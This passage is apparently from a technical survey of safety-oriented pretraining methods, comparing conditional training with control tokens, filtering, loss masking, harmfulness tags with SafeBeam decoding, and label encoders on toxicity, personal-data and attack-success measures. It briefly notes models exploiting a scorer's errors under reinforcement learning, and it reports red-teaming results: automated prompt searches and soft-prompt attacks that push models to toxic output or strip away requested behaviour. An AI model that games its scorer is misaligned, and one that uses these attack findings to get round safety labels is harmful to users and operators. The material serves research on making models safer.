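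The formula also shows when a strict threshold helps. Suppose the scorer approves only 5% of clean text and only 0.05% of toxic text. The factor is then 0.01, and the toxic share falls to 0.04% after the ordinary prompt and to 0.7% after the hostile one. The benefit depends on how much more often the scorer approves clean text than toxic text, so a strict threshold can work even if it rejects much of the clean text, as long as it rejects nearly all the toxic text. This may be why such an extreme toxicity threshold worked well for Korbak and colleagues.

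### How filtering differs if the unit is the same

Filtering and conditional training have the same target, P(x | good), if both are applied to the same unit, such as a document. A model trained only on approved documents learns the distribution of approved documents. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, labeling each document would have no advantage over deleting the bad ones.

In practice data is limited, and a model trained on labelled text learns from more of it than a model trained only on good text. What it learns from bad text also helps it write good text, because it uses the same parameters for both.

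Unlike filtering, labeling sentences also lets the model see good text in response to bad text. Suppose a forum thread contains an insult followed by a calm answer. The insult gets the "bad" token and the answer gets the "good" one, so the model learns what a good answer to an insult looks like. A filter would remove either the insult, leaving the answer without its context, or the whole thread, including the answer. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to removing all unsafe text, because the model then doesn't learn to steer back to safety when unsafe text turns up in a conversation.

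A method called loss masking lies between the two. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, left unwanted tokens in the text, where the model could use them as context, but didn't train it to predict them. Applied to sentences, the objective would be

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}(x)=\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\ge t}\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})$$

Ideally, the result is again a model that gives good continuations of both good and bad contexts. The method needs no control token, and the model never practises writing the bad sentences. Rathi and Radford note a possible drawback, that the model may still form useful internal representations of the unwanted text by reading it, so they also tested a version that replaced the unwanted tokens with a placeholder.

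In their 2023 comparison, Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents but labelled single sentences or lines. Korbak calls this mismatch unfortunate in a footnote to his thesis, and explains that a model trained on text with pieces missing would have needed further changes before it could generate full documents.

The mismatch probably favoured labelling. Rathi and Radford aimed for models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology, and trained 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out of the data. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering single tokens consistently reduced biology ability less than filtering documents. This evidence is indirect because medical knowledge is a different target from toxicity, but some of the advantage of labels over filtering in 2023 may have come from the smaller unit and not from the labels.

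### Imitating approved text instead of maximising the score

In a post about their results, Korbak and colleagues argue that conditional training is less likely to exploit mistakes in the scorer than training that maximises the score. They compare it to quantilization, a proposal for safer decision-making in which a system picks from the top few percent of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. An absurdly high score is often a scoring error, and it does not make a quantilizer more likely to choose that option over the others in the top few percent.

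The formula for P(x | good) implies that the "good" token can make a text at most 1/P(good) times as common as it was in the training data. Suppose a kind of veiled insult makes up 0.1% of the text and the scorer always approves it. In the worked example, where 92% of text is good, its share can rise only to 0.11%. A system that maximised the score would have no such limit, and if the veiled insult got the highest score of all, it would ideally produce that insult every time.

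However, the protection weakens as the threshold gets stricter. If only 5% of text counts as good, the same insult could rise to 2% of the output. A stricter threshold removes more of the toxicity that the scorer detects, but it can also amplify the scorer's errors. The bound assumes that the model imitates its training data perfectly, so a real model may deviate from it.

Another argument is that conditional training is offline, meaning the model learns from a fixed dataset and never from its own output. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for text it generates, so it can come across a weakness in the scorer and learn to exploit it. Korbak and colleagues present these arguments as hypotheses that their experiments only partly support. They also expect reinforcement learning to remain more efficient at turning a model into a usable assistant.

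### The comparison of 2023

To compare the six objectives, Korbak and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Each model saw 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the compute-optimal amount for that size. The training text was 1.95 million documents from the Pile for the toxicity and personal-data tasks, and 1.5 million Python files for the code-style task. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each objective and task.

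To measure the misalignment score, they then drew 4,096 samples from each model, each between 10 and 128 tokens long. The only prompt was a start-of-document marker, followed by the "good" token for the conditionally trained models.

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011, about 13 times lower, with conditional training. Each sample's score is a probability from the classifier, so an average of 0.0141 could mean that 1.4% of samples scored 1 and the rest 0, or that many samples had low scores. Korbak and colleagues therefore also looked at the worst samples, including the expected maximum score among 25, and found similar reductions.

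The drop probably overstates the real improvement, because the same classifier assigned the labels and rated the output. In the worked example, such a test would measure no toxicity, although 0.87% of the text was toxic. The measured average of 0.0011 is about twice the labelling threshold of 0.00056, which suggests that even this small model had learned quite well which text the classifier would rate "good". The comparison is rough, because the classifier rated whole samples in the test and single sentences in training.

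On personal data, conditional training also had the lowest score of the six, 0.0013 items per character, or one item in about 770 characters. On code style, filtering did best and conditional training came second. Filtering came second on the other two tasks, despite its coarser unit. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but had little effect on personal data or code style.

Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression improved only slightly on standard pretraining. The settings for reward weighting explain much of its result. On toxicity, β was 1, which leaves a certainly toxic sentence with more than a third of its normal weight. On personal data, β was 10. A 100-character sentence with one phone number has a score of −0.01, so its weight is e<sup>−0.001</sup>, or 0.999, which is almost the same as in standard pretraining. For advantage weighting, β was 0.1 on the same task,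 so one extra item of personal data in such a sentence changes its weight by only about 10%. Korbak and colleagues chose β by comparing misalignment and capability across the settings they tried, but their experiments don't rule out better results from much stronger weighting.

With either conditional training or filtering, the misalignment score kept falling until the end of training, so more data might have lowered it further. In each of the three tasks, no other objective beat conditional training on both misalignment and general capability. Every other objective was beaten on both in at least one task. Conditional training from the start also did better than adding the labels only for the last half or last tenth of training.

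### Prompts designed to cause bad output

Samples without a prompt show how a model behaves when nobody is trying to provoke it. To test the models under pressure, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, search for prompts that led to bad output. The search started from a pool of existing prompts and ran for ten rounds:

1. The model under test answers each new prompt 512 times, and the average misalignment score of its answers becomes the prompt's score.
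2. The program draws four prompts from the pool, with the most effective ones the most likely to come up.
3. InstructGPT sees these four as examples and writes 20 more, which join the pool.

Korbak and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times for each model and task. On toxicity and personal data, the average score over the pool after ten rounds was up to ten times lower for conditional training than for standard pretraining. It was also well below standard pretraining's score after one round.

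None of the models was safe against the search, though. For every objective that used the scores, the average score kept rising and showed no clear sign of levelling off by the tenth round. This must be mostly because the models had learned only imperfectly to follow the label. Enough abusive text in the prompt can outweigh a single control token. Text that the scorer missed in the training data can't explain the rise, because the same scorer rated the answers and would have missed similar text there too.

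Averages also understate what a real attacker could do, because an attacker would use the most effective prompts. On toxicity, the best prompt against the standard model had an average score of 0.96, and the best against the conditional model only 0.16. On personal data, the conditional model did worse. The most effective prompts against it were lists of email addresses, with a score of 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the best prompt against the standard model. A score of 0.058 means about one item of personal data in every 17 characters, so the model evidently continued the list. The addresses in the prompts looked like placeholders, which makes the failure less serious than a leak of real data, but the label still did not stop the model from continuing an obvious pattern.

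Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust objective on toxicity. The most effective prompt against it had a score of only 0.008, and the advantage persisted on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. On personal data, however, it was the least robust of the five objectives that used the scores, and the only one that was not clearly better than standard pretraining. The model trained with it on toxicity also had very low accuracy on a reading comprehension test, so some of its robustness may be a result of damage to the model.

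### Larger models and newer objectives

These results are dated and come from very small models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the comparison as early work at the scale of 100 million parameters. The larger of the two models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study that adds written reflections to pretraining documents, has 3 billion parameters and saw 500 billion tokens. That is 24 times the parameters and 150 times the tokens of the models in the comparison, or about 3,600 times the training computation. The derivation of the target of conditional training doesn't depend on size, but how close a model gets to that target does, and the ranking of the six objectives may too.

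Newer objectives can also replace the fixed classifier with a strong language model as judge. Tan and colleagues, at Meta, split each document into a beginning and a 128-token continuation. A finished model rewrites the continuation if it is unsafe. It also judges the candidate continuations, which can include the original, the rewrite and several that the model in training has produced. The model in training still sees unsafe beginnings, as it does with sentence labels, but it doesn't have to imitate the unsafe continuations.

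They tested several objectives by further training a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. The safety score in the table (higher is better) is an average over five test sets, on which another language model judged whether the output was safe.

| Further training | Safety score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.9 |
| Standard pretraining on web text selected for unsafe content | 75.5 |
| Imitating whichever candidate the judge scores highest | 85.0 |
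| Raising the best candidate's probability relative to the worst, with 16 of the model's own continuations | 91.1 |

Imitating the highest-scoring candidate did no better on safety than imitating the rewritten text without a judge. The larger gain came from changing the objective to compare good and bad candidates. But when Tan and colleagues trained the same model from scratch, the choice of objective made little difference to safety. Safety scores were 85.2 for standard pretraining, 96.7 for standard pretraining on rewritten continuations, and 97.5 for the best objective with a judge. The judge made a much larger difference to writing quality.

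A model can also score high on safety because its output is meaningless. In one variant, the model imitated a single continuation of its own at each step, with no judge. It ended up producing strings of words and symbols that made no sense but, as Tan and colleagues note, were safe. The same caution applies to the low toxicity of the unlikelihood model in 2023.

The objective with the best result in the table lacks two advantages of conditional training. The model learns from its own output, so the argument that offline training protects against exploiting the scorer no longer applies. Training also takes far more compute, because the model generates 16 continuations for every prompt, and the judge rates each one five times for safety and five times for quality. Conditional training needs one pass of a classifier over the text, followed by ordinary next-token prediction.

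## What the labels look like and where they go

Conditional training works with any label that accompanies one kind of text and not the other. Korbak and colleagues put one of two control tokens before nearly every sentence or line of code. Prabhumoye and colleagues put a number or an ordinary sentence in front of some of their 2,000-token samples. Maini and colleagues scattered a single warning token through unsafe text and added nothing to safe text. These designs differ in so many ways that their overall results don't show which choices matter. Experiments that vary one choice within a single study are more informative, but few exist.

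### New tokens and ordinary words

A new control token starts out meaningless, which is no handicap in pretraining from scratch because every other token does too. It does matter when developers add the token to a model that already has a vocabulary, as Korbak and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments. They set each new token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, to the average of all existing embeddings plus a little random noise. The models still became noticeably worse in both capability and misalignment score for the first 100 million tokens.

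A label written as a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post", uses words that also appear in other training text, which may help the model learn what the label means. But a web page can contain the same words by chance, whereas a new control token appears only where developers put it.

Control tokens can take up more space than longer labels if they are inserted more often. Prabhumoye and colleagues reserved 48 of every 2,048 token positions for their label, or 2.3%, while one control token before every 20-token sentence takes up nearly 5%.

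Plain-text labels also work in very large training runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes labeling each training example with a readable line of text that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The labels were meant to speed up learning rather than improve safety.

### A number or a sentence

The NVIDIA study compared two ways of writing the same Perspective API scores as labels. In the numeric variant, samples with a score of 0.5 or more began with "toxicity: 0.5", and samples below 0.1 began with "toxicity: 0.1". In the sentence variant, the program picked one of three phrasings at random, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" or an instruction to complete the text in a respectable manner.

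Prabhumoye and colleagues left some toxic and some nontoxic samples unlabelled, so that the model would also see such text in its ordinary form. Both variants labelled 90% of the toxic samples, or 3.7% of all samples. The sentence variant also labelled 90% of the nontoxic samples, but the numeric variant labelled only 50%. Neither variant labelled samples with scores in between. This left about 65% of all samples unlabelled in the sentence variant and 79% in the numeric one.

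They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, on either 96 million or 150 million samples (about 190 or 300 billion tokens). For comparison, they trained standard models on unlabelled text and filtered models on data in which nontoxic samples replaced all samples that scored 0.5 or more. They then ran the full RealToxicityPrompts test on every model, with continuations of at most 20 tokens. They tested the labelled models twice, once with the nontoxic label in front of every prompt and once without it.

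The table gives the range of toxicity probability across the four combinations of model size and data, and the average reduction compared with standard pretraining.

| Training | Toxicity probability | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35–0.37 | – |
| Filtering | 0.29–0.31 | 17% |
| Number, label requested | 0.16–0.18 | 54% |
| Number, no label requested | 0.31–0.34 | 11% |
| Sentence, label requested | 0.14–0.15 | 61% |
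| Sentence, no label requested | 0.33–0.34 | 8% |

When the label was requested, the sentence variant reduced toxicity probability by 61%, to as low as 0.14. In a further run, with an 8.3-billion-parameter model, the probability fell by 69.5%, to 0.11.

The sentence seems to work better than the number, but the two variants also differed in how many nontoxic samples they labelled. For the smaller model and dataset, Prabhumoye and colleagues trained both variants with equal shares. The reductions in toxicity probability, with the label requested, were as follows:

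| Nontoxic samples labelled | Number | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 43.5% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| 90% | 59.9% | 59.3% |

Neither the sentence nor the numeric label wins consistently, and at 90% they are practically equal. The sentence's advantage in the main results therefore probably comes from more labelled samples rather than from its wording. Prabhumoye and colleagues kept the numeric label at 50% because that share gave the best average across all their tests, including those of capability.

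The number of different labels seems to matter more. The numeric variant has only two values. When Prabhumoye and colleagues instead wrote out each sample's score to two decimals, toxicity probability fell by only 7%, compared with 36% for the two-value version. (Their main results give 50% for the two-value version with the same model and data, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large either way.) A likely reason is that the exact scores spread the labelled samples over about 60 labels, so each label appears less often in training and the model has to learn that 0.01 and 0.07 mean nearly the same thing. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for learning speed. Precise quality scores in front of the text helped, but rounded ones didn't.

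The gap between 61% for the label and 17% for the filter exaggerates the label's advantage. The filter removed only the 4.14% of samples that scored 0.5 or more, whereas the nontoxic label marked samples below 0.1, the cleanest third of the corpus. Stricter filters did better, but none matched the label. For the smaller model and dataset, a threshold of 0.4 reduced toxicity probability by 30.8% and a threshold of 0.35 by 36.8%, compared with 59.3% for the sentence label. Prabhumoye and colleagues didn't try lower thresholds because they would have had trouble finding enough nontoxic text to replace what they removed.

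### When nobody requests the label

Most of the reduction in toxicity disappeared when the label was missing from the prompt. The sentence variant then reduced toxicity probability by only 8%, less than half as much as filtering, which needs no label. With 8.3 billion parameters, the reduction fell from 69.5% with the label to 13.4% without it.

The make-up of the unlabelled text helps to explain this. In the sentence variant, it consisted of samples with middle-range scores (61.3% of the whole corpus) and the few others that the program had skipped (a further 3.5% with scores below 0.1 and 0.4% with scores of 0.5 or more). A model that gets no label should imitate this mixture, 94% of which comes from the middle range. The mixture contains very little clearly toxic text, but it also lacks nine in ten of the cleanest samples, whereas filtering removes the toxic samples and keeps all the clean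 ones.

If this explanation is right, labelling fewer nontoxic samples should make the model less toxic when prompted without a label. In three of the four combinations of model size and data, the model trained with 11% of nontoxic samples labelled was less toxic without a label than the model trained with 90% labelled. The differences in toxicity reduction were small, about 2 to 5 percentage points, and in the fourth combination the order was reversed.

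A model trained this way produces much less toxic text only if the software adds the label to every prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the model would write toxic text if someone used the toxic label instead.

### How much of the text needs a label

Korbak and colleagues put a control token before all but a random 1% of sentences. They left those unlabelled because they measured capability partly by how well a model predicted text written by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and that text has no control tokens. They conjecture that a model that has only seen sentences with tokens may predict such text badly, even if it knows the language well. Leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled slightly improved the capability score and had a negligible effect on the misalignment score. They report no test of other percentages. Fan and colleagues left the label out of 10% of their data.

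Much sparser labelling can also work. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data. In the NVIDIA study's sparsest test of the sentence variant, only 11% of the nontoxic samples had a label, and labelled samples, toxic and nontoxic together, made up about 7.5% of the corpus. With the label requested, toxicity probability fell by 27% to 37% in the 357-million-parameter models and by 51% to 60% in the 1.3-billion-parameter models. With 90% of the nontoxic samples labelled, it fell by 59% to 64% in models of both sizes.

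The larger models got most of the benefit from a small share of labels, perhaps because they learn more from each labelled example. At the 11% share, however, training on 150 million samples gave a smaller reduction than training on 96 million for both model sizes, even though the larger dataset contained more labelled samples. Prabhumoye and colleagues don't explain why. At the 90% share, the amount of data made almost no difference.

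Partial labelling could also reduce the computation needed for scoring, but it didn't in this study because the program scored every sample before selecting which ones to label. To save computation, a developer would have to pick samples at random and score only those. The unscored samples would then contain toxic text at its usual rate, and without a label the model would probably behave much like one from standard pretraining.

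### One label per document, sample or sentence

Korbak and colleagues report that conditional training worked "substantially better" with a label on every sentence or line than with one label for the whole text, as in CTRL, but they give no figures for this comparison.

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared working with whole documents and with 2,000-token samples, but only for filtering. In a 357-million-parameter model, removing documents that scored 0.5 or more reduced toxicity probability by 4.6%, while replacing samples by the same rule reduced it by 16%. Part of the difference may be because the document filter removed only 2.5% of the data and did not replace it with clean text.

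Prabhumoye and colleagues scored a 9,917-character document as a whole and got a toxicity score of 0.085, low enough for the nontoxic label. When they split it into pieces of up to 5,000 characters, the average score was 0.243, well above the limit for that label.

Another likely advantage of labeling every sentence is that the label is never more than a sentence away from the text it describes. With one label per sample, the model has to apply a label it saw up to 2,000 tokens earlier, and all the text since then also affects its predictions. The NVIDIA tests couldn't have detected a label losing its effect with distance, because the continuations were at most 20 tokens long and followed a short prompt directly after the label. The 61% reduction shows that one label per sample is enough for short continuations, but not whether the label still works several paragraphs later.

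Sentence labels complicate generation. The model learns that a new label follows each sentence, so the software that generates text has to handle these extra tokens.

### Labels before, after and inside the text

A label can be used to request text only if it comes before that text, because a language model writes from beginning to end. Fan and colleagues also tried putting labels at the end, where the model learns to predict the label from the text. This speeds up learning with some labels.

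If the label comes first, the model doesn't have to learn to predict it. *Step 3.5 Flash* trained its model to predict both the label and the text for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then kept the label in the input but excluded it from the loss. The developers assumed that the model had by then learned to use the label, and they wanted the rest of training to go entirely into predicting the text.

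Maini and colleagues used a design that relies on predicting the label. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model following the recipe for SmolLM2, an open model series. The data combined educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text, and they applied their safety scorer to 600 billion tokens.

They also used the scores to create new training text. A language model rewrote passages with scores from 1 to 3 to explain the sensitive content in context, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. It used passages with scores of 4 or 5 to write dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request, then turned such dialogues into educational articles about the ethics of the request. The rewritten web text alone exceeded 100 billion tokens.

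Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions only in segments that the scorer rated unsafe. The number of tags is 5% of the sequence length, so an unsafe passage of 2,000 tokens contains about 100. A follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, marks harmful examples with the same kind of token.

The random positions turn the tag into a harm detector. The model can't know exactly where the next tag will appear, but it can learn that tags appear only in unsafe text. If r is the share of positions with a tag, then an ideal model will predict

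$$P(\text{next token is the tag}\mid\text{text so far})\approx r\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{text so far})$$

With r = 0.05, the probability of the tag is about 5% in the middle of a clearly dangerous text and close to zero in a recipe. At inference, the SafeBeam decoding method uses this probability to avoid harmful continuations. Safe text has no tag that a user could request.

A higher tag rate is not necessarily better. It gives the model more practice with the tag, but it also breaks up the text more and uses more of the training budget. There is also a subtler problem. In training, an unsafe passage rarely runs for long without a tag, so a long stretch with no tags is itself evidence that the text is safe. At inference, neither the prompt nor the answer contains tags, even if the content is harmful. If each position independently has a chance r of holding a tag, the chance that an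 unsafe passage of n tokens contains none is

$$(1-r)^n$$

An ideal model would multiply its odds that the text is unsafe, judged by content alone, by this factor:

| Tag rate | Factor after 20 tokens | Factor after 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.54 | 0.048 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.00003 |

Suppose a 20-token request has a 50% chance of being unsafe, judging by its content alone. The missing tags would lower that estimate to about 26% at a 5% tag rate and about 11% at a 10% rate. A real model will match these figures only roughly, and plainly harmful content can outweigh the missing tags, but the problem gets worse as the tag rate rises.

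Maini and colleagues tested tag rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, each combined with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The 5% rate gave the lowest attack success rate. They attribute this to a compromise between keeping the tags sparse and giving the model a strong enough training signal. The 10% rate may also have done worse because the absence of tags at inference is misleading. They don't report separate results for the three rates, so the differences could be small. They also report no comparison between random positions and a single tag at the start of the text.

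When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, they also included a small share of tagged harmful answers so that it would continue to interpret the tag correctly. Their results for the tag therefore reflect both pretraining and fine-tuning.

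## Requesting the desired behavior at inference

A label affects the output only if the software that runs the model uses it. With the control tokens of Korbak and colleagues, the software starts the answer with the "good" token. The harmfulness tag of Maini and colleagues marks only unsafe text, so the software has to steer the model away from the tag during generation.

### Blocking the "bad" token

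One "good" control token at the start applies only to the first sentence. In training, almost every sentence had its own control token, so the model predicts a new one at the end of a sentence, and it may be "bad". If the chance of this is 3% at each of the nine boundaries in a ten-sentence answer, the chance of at least one "bad" token is 1 − 0.97<sup>9</sup>, or about 24%.

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, an online post written in response to the 2023 comparison, describes the remedy. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The software sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero at every step, then rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1:

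$$p'(v)=\frac{p(v)}{1-p(\text{bad})}\qquad\text{for every token } v \text{ other than "bad"}$$

Suppose that at the end of a sentence in an angry thread, the model gives "bad" a probability of 60%, "good" 36% and the end of the text 4%. Banning "bad" raises "good" to 90% and the end of the text to 10%. The software could also ban both tokens after the first sentence, but the model would then have to continue without a label, and only about 1% of its training sentences had none.

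The ban controls only the label, so a sentence after "good" can still be toxic if the scorer or the model has made a mistake.

The ban also acts on one label at a time, without accounting for how a sentence affects later labels. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin its answer with "Here is how to check the fuse" or "You clearly haven't read the manual", and the scorer approves both. The next label would be "good" 95% of the time after the first opening, but only 50% after the second. With the ban, the two openings remain equally likely. If the software instead generated many two-sentence answers without a ban and discarded every answer with a "bad" token, the first opening would make up 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50), or 66%, of those left. This method gives the model's exact distribution of answers in which both sentences are labeled "good", but it wastes a lot of computation when "bad" tokens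 are common.

### SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues use the probability of the tag to choose between continuations before the model commits to one. Their method, SafeBeam, modifies beam search, a standard way of generating text that keeps several partial answers, or beams, and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. With k beams, each step of SafeBeam works as follows:

1. Take the N most probable next tokens for each beam and append each one to a copy of that beam. This gives k × N candidates.
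2. Add the log-probability of the new token to the beam's running total.
3. Run the model on each candidate and read the probability that the harmfulness tag comes next.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. Of the rest, keep the k candidates with the highest running totals.

When generation ends, the program returns the beam with the highest total.

This example uses invented numbers, with one beam and four candidates. The text so far is "My neighbor keeps blocking my driveway, so I".

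| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of the tag afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| slashed | 0.35 | 3.0% | Discarded as unsafe |
| asked | 0.30 | 0.2% | Kept |
| threatened | 0.20 | 2.0% | Discarded as unsafe |
| moved | 0.10 | 0.1% | Passes the safety step, but is less likely than "asked" |

Ordinary beam search would choose "slashed". SafeBeam chooses "asked", even though "moved" has a lower tag probability, because after the safety step it ranks candidates only by likelihood. N, the number of candidates per beam, has to be larger than 2. If it were 2, discarding half would leave exactly k candidates, and likelihood would have no influence on which ones are kept.

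The tag probabilities are low because even in clearly unsafe text only about 5% of positions hold a tag. SafeBeam uses them only to rank candidates, so their low values don't matter. Because tags are placed at random, a long stretch of text can have none and look safer than it is. With an ideal model, this doesn't change the ranking, because all candidates at a given step have the same length and the missing tags lower the odds of "unsafe" by the same factor for each. A fixed cut-off, such as rejecting everything above 1%, would become less sensitive as the text grew longer.

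Because the rule is relative, it always discards half the candidates. If all four candidates continue a set of dangerous instructions, two of them still pass. In a cake recipe, where every tag probability is close to zero, the ranking is mostly noise, so the most likely candidate is discarded about half the time. SafeBeam also looks ahead only one token, so it can't avoid a harmless-looking phrase that turns harmful ten words later unless the tag probability has already begun to rise.

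SafeBeam's look-ahead requires many more model runs than ordinary beam search, though Maini and colleagues call it lightweight. Ordinary beam search runs the model once per beam for each new token. SafeBeam runs it once per candidate, but can reuse the results for the candidates it keeps at the next step. With 5 beams and 10 candidates per beam, that is 50 runs per token instead of 5. They can run in parallel, so the delay for the user may be small, but the operator still pays for the computation.

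It takes much less compute to let the model write normally, without look-ahead, and stop as soon as it produces the tag. However, this method stops unsafe text late. If each token of an unsafe text has a 5% chance of being the tag, the tag has a 64% chance of appearing within 20 tokens and a 99.4% chance within 100. By then the user may have read several sentences, unless the software holds the text back until it is complete. The published SafeBeam algorithm has no special rule for a candidate that is itself the tag. Such a candidate would usually fail the safety step, because a tag is strong evidence of unsafe text and makes further tags more likely.

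### Base models with safety pretraining

A base model continues text rather than answering requests, so the usual tests of attack success don't suit it. Maini and colleagues therefore rewrote existing sets of harmful requests as text openings for the model to complete. A request for a phishing email, for example, could become the start of a guide to phishing. The attack success rate was 44% after standard pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining.

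This fourfold reduction came before any instruction tuning, but it can't be attributed to the tag alone because the safer model had also learned from the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. The rate was substantially lower both with and without SafeBeam, so the decoding method can't account for all of the improvement.

A separate test measured attack success rates after instruction tuning and benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. The rate was 38.8% for a model with standard pretraining, 20.0% for one pretrained on all the rewritten data but without tags, and about 8% for one that also had tags in its pretraining. In this test, the tags and any use of them in decoding with SafeBeam therefore accounted for at most about 12 of the roughly 31 percentage points by which the rate fell, and the rewritten data accounted for most of the rest.

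Separating the effects of tagging and SafeBeam on those 12 points would require testing the same tagged model with ordinary decoding and with SafeBeam. Tagging could plausibly help even with ordinary decoding, because the absence of tags in a prompt would act as a weak "good" label. Such a prompt resembles safe text, so an ideal model would more often continue it as safe texts continue, for example with a warning or a refusal.

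### Labels in a separate input

A control token sits in the same stream of text as the user's prompt, and enough hostile text can outweigh it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, moved the labels into an input of their own. Their starting point is that a model without labels has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing:

$$P(\text{next token}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{\text{kinds}}P(\text{kind}\mid\text{context})\times P(\text{next token}\mid\text{kind and context})$$

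The kind of document might be a Wikipedia article or a Reddit comment. Whoever writes the context controls the probability of each kind, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the model toward Reddit comments. If the operator specifies the kind, the model no longer has to infer it from the context. But the context still affects the probability of the next token, so an attacker could in principle write text that leads the model to ignore the specified kind.

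The labels describe what a text is about and how it is written, and they come from another model's internal activity. Castillo and colleagues ran each segment of about 256 tokens through Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any token. They kept 16,261 of its 65,536 features, dropping those too rare, too common or hard to interpret. Finally, they grouped similar features and selected the groups that best covered the training text. This gave their larger model a vocabulary of 844 labels, each with a plain-language description.

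About 100 of the 844 labels apply to a typical segment. For each segment, training used the labels that applied most strongly, marked as positive, and some that did not apply, marked as negative. The number of each varied at random, up to 48. A wide vocabulary means developers don't have to decide before pretraining which behaviors they will later want to control. With only "good" and "bad" tokens, adding another property means scoring the text and pretraining again.

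A second network, the encoder, processes these labels, and every layer of the network that generates the text can use the encoder's output. Information flows only from the encoder to the generating network, so the text cannot change how the encoder represents the labels.

The text network will learn to use the labels only if they help it predict. Write C for the text so far, F for the labels and Y for the next segment. Without labels, the average loss on a segment can't fall below H(Y | C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. With labels, the limit is H(Y | C, F). The difference is the information that the labels add to the context:

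$$I(Y;F\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid C,F)$$

If the labels add nothing to what the context already shows, this quantity is zero and the model can ignore them and predict the text equally well. The same applies to a "good" token in a document where every sentence is polite. To make the labels more useful, Castillo and colleagues cut the training documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and attached a continuation from elsewhere. After such a cut, the labels are a good guide to what comes next and the earlier text no longer is. The negative labels at a cut were for features that the original continuation had.

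Without a request from the operator, the model predicts the labels of its next segment and then generates text to match them. To steer the model, the software blends these predictions with the labels for a chosen concept. It can derive the concept's labels from a one-sentence description or from 144 example texts, half of which contain the concept.

### How well the requests worked

The larger model, Mancelle-3B, has 3 billion parameters. It trained on about 500 billion tokens, which came from repeating 54 billion tokens of educational web pages many times. It was then instruction-tuned on 1.25 million conversations, 29% of which had replies written around a randomly chosen concept.

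Castillo and colleagues compared their model with three ordinary models of similar size. The closest match is Pythia-2.8B, an older open model pretrained on 300 billion tokens, which they gave the same instruction tuning without the steered conversations. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B are much stronger, each pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens. They also trained two more versions of Pythia on the steered conversations, one with the concept stated in the prompt as an instruction and the other with it stated as a list of labels.

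In the test, each model answered ten ordinary questions while the software requested an unrelated concept, such as terms from electrical circuits. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. Replies generated without a request scored about 0.3 for the concept.

The table shows results for 100 concepts, then concept scores for 50 of them under two attacks. In the prompt search, a language model proposed up to eight endings for the user's message that might suppress the concept, and kept the ones that worked. In the soft-prompt attack, an attacker with access to the model's weights added four artificial tokens and adjusted their numerical values directly.

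| Model and form of request | Concept | Fluency | Concept after prompt search | Concept after soft-prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, labels from examples | 1.31 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Mancelle-3B, labels from a description | 1.14 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Pythia with steered conversations, instruction | 1.61 | 1.08 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
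| Pythia with steered conversations, list of labels | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Mancelle-3B responded to requests about as strongly as the two stronger models, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, but the effect was far harder to undo through the prompt. For Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, the prompt search removed most of the effect, and their replies became more fluent. An instruction in the prompt competes with whatever the user adds. The tests of Mancelle-3B used full strength, at which the requested labels completely replace the model's own predictions, so the user's text could only weaken the link between labels and output. Partial strength had much less effect. At half strength, the concept score was 0.37, barely above the score with no request.

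The results for the instruction-trained version of Pythia are the hardest to reconcile with the case for pretraining. This model had the highest concept score both before and after the prompt search, although it learned about such requests only in fine-tuning. Castillo and colleagues reply that the comparison favors it because its instructions had the same form in training and in the test. That may explain its initial lead, but developers could train a model this way too.

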